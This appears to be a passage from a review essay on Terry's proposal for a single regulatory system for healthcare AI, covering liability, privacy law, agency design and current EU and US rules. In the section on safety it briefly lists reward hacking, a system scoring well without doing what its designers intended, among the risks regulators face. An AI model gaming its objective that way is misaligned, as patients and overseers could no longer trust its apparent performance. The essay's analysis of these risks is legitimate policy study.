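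The patient could also lose against every defendant. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, find that gaps in liability are likely when nobody can reconstruct the AI's reasoning, the program worked as designed and its maker followed the safety rules. The radiologist may also have acted reasonably, in which case the patient could not prove any fault or defect.

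### Sharing the liability

Chan would close this gap by treating physicians, manufacturers and hospitals as a *common enterprise* and holding them strictly liable together. The patient with the missed tumour would not have to prove whether the radiologist, the hospital or the program was at fault. Chan also expects the rule to give all three groups a strong incentive to take care.

Sundholm (2025), in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, takes up the proposal and combines it with a change at the FDA. The agency would approve adaptive AI based on a description of how its users will manage it in patient care. Under Supreme Court precedent, such approval would not guarantee protection from lawsuits, so Sundholm wants a liability rule that works when nobody can explain the AI's error. Defendants would be *jointly and severally* liable, so the patient could recover the full amount from any one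 of them.

The proposal would help patients more than defendants. Doctors, hospitals and developers would still dispute who should bear the cost, and a radiologist who did nothing wrong might have to contribute. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch the principles of injury law too far. As the title suggests, Sie's alternative is no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

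Sharkey thinks ordinary products liability can handle these claims. Courts would ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and would not need to trace each output of an opaque program to a particular person's mistake. Lawsuits would also reveal information about risks that the FDA lacked when it reviewed the product. Under this approach, the party best able to fix the problem still has an incentive to do so. It helps the patient in the example less if the developer could not have reduced the number of missed tumours at a reasonable cost.

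In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Alex Chan uses an economic model and finds no single best liability rule. The best rule may be strict liability, negligence, comparative fault or even no liability, depending on what the records of a case reveal about each party's responsibility. Chan also identifies a risk that the other proposals could create. Developers design both the records and the recommendations, and they can do so with future lawsuits in mind.

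### Whether AI is a product: the law since 2019

US courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. Sharkey cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court held that Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe app. In 2023 a federal trial court in California asked whether individual features of social media platforms resembled tangible products and found that parental controls and screen-time limits did. Sharkey also points out that the FDA already regulates medical software as a device and therefore as a product, though this does not bind state courts in injury cases.

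Another ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction could hinder patients' claims, because when a medical chatbot harms patients, the cause is often what it tells them. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would establish in law that AI systems are products. How to divide blame also remains unclear. In an October interview with Medical Economics (2025), the law professor David Simon said "the gray areas are everywhere" in AI liability.

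The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software and AI as products. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A maker can be liable for defects that arise from updates or from the product's continued learning. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

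These rules would help the patient with the missed tumour prove a defect, but a program may not be defective if it performs as well as anyone could reasonably expect. Duffourc and Gerke examined the directive when it was still a proposal and found that liability gaps could remain in both Europe and the United States. The European Commission also proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

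### The gaps in health privacy law

Terry finds three flaws in US data protection. Different industries have different rules. The rules mostly control how organisations protect and use data they already hold, and do little to limit what they collect or how long they keep it. Enforcement is split among different regulators.

HIPAA, the main health privacy law, shows the effect of the first flaw. It binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most consumer technology companies. HIPAA will probably protect information that a caregiving robot collects about a patient in a hospital. If the patient buys the same robot from a shop and uses it at home, HIPAA probably will not apply, even though the robot's cameras, microphones and other sensors may record the same information.

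The home robot's maker would still have to follow any app-store rules and avoid "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices. Terry thinks that in practice the FTC can do little more than check whether companies keep their own privacy promises. Patients may not notice the difference, because HIPAA notices at the doctor's office give the impression that the law protects all health data.

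These differences allow *regulatory arbitrage*, in which a company arranges its activities to fall under the weaker of two sets of rules. A data broker, for example, can buy a supermarket's record of someone's non-prescription medicine purchases and combine it with other data to build a health profile without using any HIPAA-protected records. The person has never dealt with the broker and has little chance to object. Companies can also obtain hospital records stripped of identifying details. HIPAA no longer covers these records, but large AI companies are probably the best equipped to work out whose they are. Terry worries that employers might use health scores to make their workforce more attractive to insurers.

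Asking for consent does not solve this. A. Michael Froomkin argues in the same special issue that big data defeats informed consent because one of its purposes is to find patterns nobody expected, and a patient can't meaningfully agree to a use the company has not yet thought of.

### Terry's remedy and its critics

Terry wants a general data protection law for every industry, and he wants the AI regulator to require companies to comply with it. He considers writing special privacy rules into AI regulation, which would bring more AI expertise to the task, but rejects the idea because it could add yet another set of rules. He leaves the details to others. Reformers favour the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model. It applies across industries and gives health data extra protection. Among other things, it requires organisations to collect only the data they need, use it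 for stated purposes and keep it for a limited time.

Terry acknowledges that these principles conflict with how developers train AI and with some companies' business models, because developers want as much data as possible and often discover new uses for it later. He replies that newer techniques can preserve many of AI's benefits while protecting people. *Federated learning* trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own records. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one person. *Homomorphic encryption* allows calculations on data that stays encrypted.

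The reply is only partly convincing, because these techniques reduce the exposure of individual records but do not determine which uses of the data are acceptable. An insurer could use them to train a model that identifies expensive patients, and the patients might object just as strongly.

Evans (2023), in *Rules for Robots, and Why Medical AI Breaks Them*, argues that privacy rules that depend on individual consent can bias the data used to train AI, for instance if some groups consent less often than others, and that the resulting AI may worsen inequities in healthcare. Evans looks to an older approach in medical privacy law, which relies on the duties of those who hold the data. This criticism applies more to a law built mainly on consent than to Terry's proposal, since Terry also distrusts consent and the GDPR allows some medical and research uses of data without it.

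### Privacy law since 2019

Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither. Terry had reported that privacy advocates feared a weak federal law would override stronger state laws, and whether federal law should do so became a major dispute over both bills.

States have done more. California's 2018 privacy law, which Terry discusses, lets people find out what data companies hold about them and stop its sale, but it exempts data that HIPAA covers. About 20 states had broad consumer privacy laws by the start of 2026. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closer to what Terry wanted. Companies need consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, and separate permission to sell it. The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, so it covers a health profile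 built from supermarket purchases. But it applies only to health data in one state, and it also exempts data that HIPAA covers. New York's governor vetoed a similar bill in December 2025.

The FTC has also become more active than Terry's account suggests. In 2023 it took action against GoodRx, a drug-discount company that had shared users' health information with Facebook and Google despite promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The FTC was partly enforcing a company's promises, as Terry described, but it also used its Health Breach Notification Rule for the first time. The rule requires companies outside HIPAA to report unauthorised disclosures of health records, and in 2024 the agency made clear that it covers health apps. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about their companion chatbots, such as how the companies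 use personal information from conversations.

Health data collected by a home robot therefore has more legal protection than in 2019, but how much depends on the state where the owner lives. In Washington, the robot's maker may need consent before collecting health data that the robot does not need for its work. In a state with no comparable law, the maker can still set most of the terms in its privacy policy.

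## The single system Terry proposes, and how others have received it

Terry proposes replacing two regulatory systems, and their device and practice-of-medicine tests, with one. The proposal is an outline rather than a draft law. Besides safety and efficacy, regulators would examine what goes into an AI product, such as its training data, and what results from it, such as costs and effects on society. The same principles would apply to AI in every industry. The system would take account of how people and machines work together, and it would be in place before AI primacy.

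Other speakers at the Yale event also looked beyond safety and efficacy. In the title of his post in *Symposium on The Law And Policy Of AI, Robotics, and Telemedicine* (2018), Fazal Khan asks whether those two standards are sufficient for robots that care for older people. In the same collection, Sharona Hoffman argues for a new anti-discrimination mandate.

Terry concedes that healthcare has a good case for its own rules, because patients are vulnerable and their data is sensitive. But he argues that separate rules for each industry would leave companies unsure which ones applied and would invite regulatory arbitrage. Medicine could still have specific rules as long as they derived from the general principles, which makes the proposal less radical than it sounds. Terry points out that European data protection law already treats health data this way.

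The point about people and machines comes from a 2018 European Commission report, which criticised the view that technologies are neutral tools and humans are their masters. For example, a rule that a doctor must approve every recommendation made by software assumes that years of using the software don't change the doctor's judgement.

### Graded judgements and a single agency

Terry dislikes the labels "safe" and "unsafe" because AI products involve different trade-offs. One product may need an especially high standard of safety, another especially high transparency. For a workable list of what to assess, he uses the seven requirements in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

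A regulator could grade a product on each of these, but it would still have to decide whether the company may sell the product. Terry does not explain how the grades would combine, or how much transparency a maker could give up for better accuracy. Grading a product is more useful if the regulator can do more than approve or reject it, such as allowing sale only to specialists or only with close monitoring. The FDA already does some of this: it sorts devices into three classes by risk and can restrict how people use them.

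Terry says that who would run the system is largely outside the article's scope. He mentions a proposal by Sandra Wachter and colleagues for a body that would audit algorithms, and thinks an independent AI agency "may be the preferable solution". If legislators create a new regulator, he wants it to cover all AI, not just healthcare. He also worries that a debate about a "super-regulator" could distract from improving the rules. The idea of an AI agency already had some political support. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* recounts that the European Parliament called for a European agency for robotics and AI in February 2017.

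### Whose values

Terry wants the new rules to rest on widely accepted ethical principles. He reviews statements by Google, IBM, the European Commission, the AMA and a group of bioethicists, and finds that they often mention transparency, avoiding bias, equity, cost-effectiveness and data protection. He does not try to combine the statements into a single code. He also notes that some of the AMA's principles are less about ethics than about securing physicians a role in developing AI.

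Principles this general are easy to agree on, but American healthcare often departs from them because it rations care by price. AI built for that system could do the same. Terry therefore asks how the public could check the values that developers program into medical machines.

His model is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues in which people chose whose lives a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. It drew almost 40 million responses from over 200 countries. Respondents clearly preferred to save the young, but regulators have tended to reject discrimination by age. Terry expects the ethical choices in healthcare AI to need similar study and "popular validation".

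The experiment also shows the difficulty with this idea. If the public wanted a hospital's AI to favour younger patients, Terry's demand for public validation would conflict with his demand for non-discrimination, and he does not say which should prevail. The respondents were volunteers, so even 40 million answers may not represent what most people think.

Terry also asks who should profit when companies train AI on public health data. DeepMind, for instance, obtained broad access to patient records from a British hospital trust. Critics usually treat such deals as threats to privacy, but Terry thinks they also raise the question of private profit. He quotes a House of Lords committee that wanted the National Health Service to share its data only in ways that let the country recoup the data's value. He doubts that this argument would gain much support in the United States, where private organisations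 deliver most care, and he proposes no way to divide the proceeds.

### Safety and value for money

Terry is surprisingly conservative on safety. He thinks "something akin to the FDA's risk-based model" would probably be adequate, with additions for problems specific to AI. The most important of these problems is that an AI product's safety depends on its training data as well as its hardware and code.

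Terry also cites a list of risks by Robert Challen and colleagues, which he thinks could help regulators write checklists. One short-term risk is *distributional shift*, in which patients differ from those in the training data. A medium-term risk is the *self-fulfilling prediction*: if doctors withdraw treatment from patients whose deaths a program has predicted, those patients will die and the program will look accurate. A longer-term risk is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

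Terry can consistently reject the test for what counts as a device while keeping the FDA's model of giving riskier products closer scrutiny. But keeping that model weakens the case for a new system, since Congress could extend the FDA's authority instead.

The bigger change would be to assess whether a product is worth using. The FDA asks whether a device works for its intended purpose, but not whether it works better than the alternatives or justifies its price. Terry wants regulators to consider at least comparative effectiveness, and preferably cost-effectiveness as well.

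Terry illustrates the need with driverless cars. Enthusiasts claimed the cars would prevent nearly all road deaths, because human error plays a part in 94% of serious crashes, but closer analysis suggested they would save far fewer lives. He expects similar claims about medical AI, which may avoid a doctor's mistakes but make others.

Terry would use the same evidence to manage job losses. If governments tax automation, as Bill Gates has suggested, they could put a higher tax on a machine that displaces many workers for little benefit than on one that greatly reduces healthcare costs.

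Other countries mostly use cost-effectiveness to decide what their health systems will buy and at what price. Terry does not say whether poor cost-effectiveness would keep a product off the American market. If it did, patients could lose access to a safe and effective product that they were willing to pay for themselves.

### Machines that seem to care

Terry thinks regulators may also have to consider empathy. He mentions a California doctor who appeared on a robot's video screen to tell a patient that he was dying, which upset the patient's family. For now, clinicians can supply the compassion that machines lack. Later, designers could make machines imitate it, and Terry asks whether we want them to "fake it". Attention to a patient's circumstances can improve a diagnosis and provide comfort, but a convincing imitation could exploit a vulnerable person's trust. Terry leaves the question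 open, though he suggests that caregiving robots and robots that comfort the dying may need limits.

A simpler safeguard is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that made phone calls in a convincingly human voice, and critics called it deceptive for not identifying itself. Terry thinks this disclosure matters particularly in healthcare, where a chatbot might look for signs of depression in how a patient speaks.

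Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine does little for a frightened patient who knows this and relies on it anyway. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* argues that the law should also consider whether the AI made it easier for the patient to get care, and whether a worried patient could reliably reach a person. Terry's demand for attention to how people and machines work together is rather abstract, and these questions make it somewhat more concrete.

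### Fairness and transparency

Terry describes the issues of discrimination, health equity and transparency as a battle for the "soul" of healthcare AI. Discrimination can start with the data, as when developers use mainly images of light skin to train a program to recognise skin cancer. It can also come from how people use an accurate program. AI is good at dividing populations into groups, so a health service could use it to reach the people in greatest need, and an insurer could use it to avoid them.

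Health equity is a broader aim that includes reducing existing differences in health and their causes. Terry imagines two ways AI could increase inequality. It could become a premium service for the rich, or the cheap alternative for most people while a few still see "real" doctors. He also cites Price's warning that programs trained in well-resourced hospitals may give worse advice in poorer ones.

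Transparency matters partly because people cannot easily find bias in a program they do not understand. Terry's example is Deep Patient, a system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that learned from 700,000 patient records and predicted disease very well. He asks whether, if it had failed, doctors and patients could have found out why. He also wants openness about data deals between AI companies and hospitals, because these deals may improve the algorithm and help the hospital but do little for the patients who supplied the data.

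### Two of Terry's cases

Terry briefly mentions a care robot that must choose which of two chronically ill patients to bathe first. His principles rule out some reasons for choosing, such as a patient's race, but they do not determine who goes first if one patient has a higher risk of infection and the other is more distressed. Safety favours the patient at higher risk, empathy favours the more distressed one, and cost-effectiveness might favour whoever takes less time.

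Terry's system would at least require someone to explain how the robot chooses which resident to help first, which reviewers checking whether it can bathe people safely might never consider. But nurses make such choices every day without asking a regulator. It may be enough for the regulator to ban unacceptable reasons and let the nursing home set the order.

Terry also considers a diagnostic program that finds far more disease than doctors do now. He asks whether its operators should lower its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, because the health system cannot afford to treat everyone it would diagnose. He calls this a potentially "troubling new form of healthcare rationing".

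Making a test less sensitive can have good medical reasons, such as reducing false alarms. Doing so because treatment is scarce is different, because the patient has a disease that the program could have found. Cost-effectiveness might support the lower setting, but transparency would require the operators to disclose it and their reasons. Many patients would then presumably prefer to receive the diagnosis and compete openly for treatment. Terry's principles work better here than in the bathing case, because much of the harm comes from concealment.

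### The states and the rest of medical law

The most serious gap in the proposal is that Terry does not explain what would happen to state control of medicine. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) shows how much law this involves. It reviews the rules for primary care, using New York as its example, and covers federal limits on kickbacks and self-referral, Medicare law, state licensing and misconduct rules, clinic requirements, and malpractice cases. Several bodies share oversight because primary care is a service, not a product.

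An AI regulator could take over these rules whenever software does the work, but Congress would then have to override a lot of state law. The states could instead keep control of doctors while the AI regulator controlled the software. A decision made jointly by a doctor and a program would then fall under two regulators again, which is the problem Terry set out to solve.

### Froomkin's centre and the case for existing agencies

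In *Organizing the Federal Government's Regulation of AI*, Froomkin agrees with Terry that the law should not treat most medical AI issues separately from AI in general. But he considers the policy questions complicated and would start more cautiously, with a think tank and coordination centre in the White House to advise federal agencies and state and local governments.

Such a centre could start work without displacing any state law, though nobody would have to follow its advice. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) later similarly proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service. The president would create it by executive order to support federal agencies, including with regulation.

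A body that depends on the president can also change direction when a new president takes office. Under President Trump, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI governance at a crossroads* welcomed the new name as a sign of "fewer safety worries and regulations".

Others doubt that the United States needs another agency. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* counts 15 cabinet agencies and 50 independent federal commissions, and notes that many federal bodies are already considering how AI affects their fields. Coleman (2024), a health policy researcher, considers the FDA's existing classes for software adequate and opposes broad AI rules written before problems appear.

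The best argument on this side is that an agency for all AI would have to understand heart disease, credit scoring and aviation, whereas the FDA already employs people who understand heart disease. Terry could reply that specialists can apply general principles, but this supports common principles more than it supports a single agency.

The International Center for Law & Economics shares Terry's wish for national uniformity but would achieve it with fewer rules. It wants Congress to block state laws on how companies design, train and validate AI models. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and federal agencies could act against "demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm is a poor approach in medicine because injuries can be permanent and a patient may never learn that a program missed a tumour.

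### Current law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to Terry's design. It covers AI in all industries and sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. High-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software, must meet standards for data quality, transparency, accuracy and human oversight. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

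But the Act did not replace two systems with one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Act as adding a layer to the EU's existing law on medical devices. The Act also has more than one enforcer. LawAI notes that in Germany, for example, national market surveillance authorities enforce it alongside the EU's AI Office. Member states still license doctors, and the Act does not assess cost-effectiveness. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving medical devices mainly to device law, which would move the EU further from Terry's model.

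The Act's requirement for human oversight also falls short of what Terry wanted. The Cato Institute (2026) discusses concerns from a paper on autonomous surgery that neither the Act nor the FDA clearly defines such oversight in an operating room, where a surgeon may have only seconds to intervene.

The United States has no comparable law. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Regulation of Health and Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, Michelle Mello and Glenn Cohen found that the Trump administration reduced federal oversight in its first weeks, rescinding a 2023 executive order on AI and dismissing many staff in the FDA's digital health unit. They expected lawsuits, private contracts and state rules to fill the gap. Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) reports that two private bodies, the Joint Commission (which accredits hospitals)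 and the Coalition for Health AI, issued recommendations in September 2025 that leave most of the work to individual facilities.

Some American rules serve Terry's aims individually, without the single system he proposes. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from decision-support tools. That year Colorado passed a law closer to Terry's universal approach. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, it requires developers of high-risk AI in any field to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. California's laws are narrower. One requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Another requires a human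 to review insurers' AI-assisted coverage decisions.

Terry's deadline may already have passed for some tasks. In Utah's prescription-renewal trial, software arguably takes over one small part of medical decision-making once physicians no longer check each renewal first. Chambers and Partners' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,250 AI devices and that 81% of physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey used AI professionally, but neither figure establishes AI primacy.

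### How scholars have used the article

Terry's article had readers early on, and the version on SSRN, a repository for working papers, has been downloaded at least 1,279 times. At least two later works cite it, and probably more do, but neither of those two citations shows that the main proposal persuaded anyone.

Blake's *Regulating Care Robots* (2020) cites the article twice in the footnotes to its introduction. One note lists it among four "good overviews" of the legal issues, three of them by Terry. The other cites it for the roles AI can play in healthcare. Blake thanks Terry for comments on a draft, so these citations are weak evidence of the article's wider influence.

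Blake's own plan is also quite unlike a single system because it gives separate duties to healthcare providers, institutions, robot makers and government agencies. For instance, providers would revise their ethical codes and licensing rules, and hospitals would rely on their ethics committees. This plan would be easier to carry out because each group could start with the powers it already has, but it would keep the divided oversight that Terry criticised.

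The other work is Benny Chan's 2022 article on liability, which cites Terry only on whether software counts as a product. Both works therefore use Terry's article as a survey of the field, and neither citation addresses the five design features. The EU's AI Act resembles Terry's proposal partly because both drew on the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, so the resemblance is not evidence of his influence.
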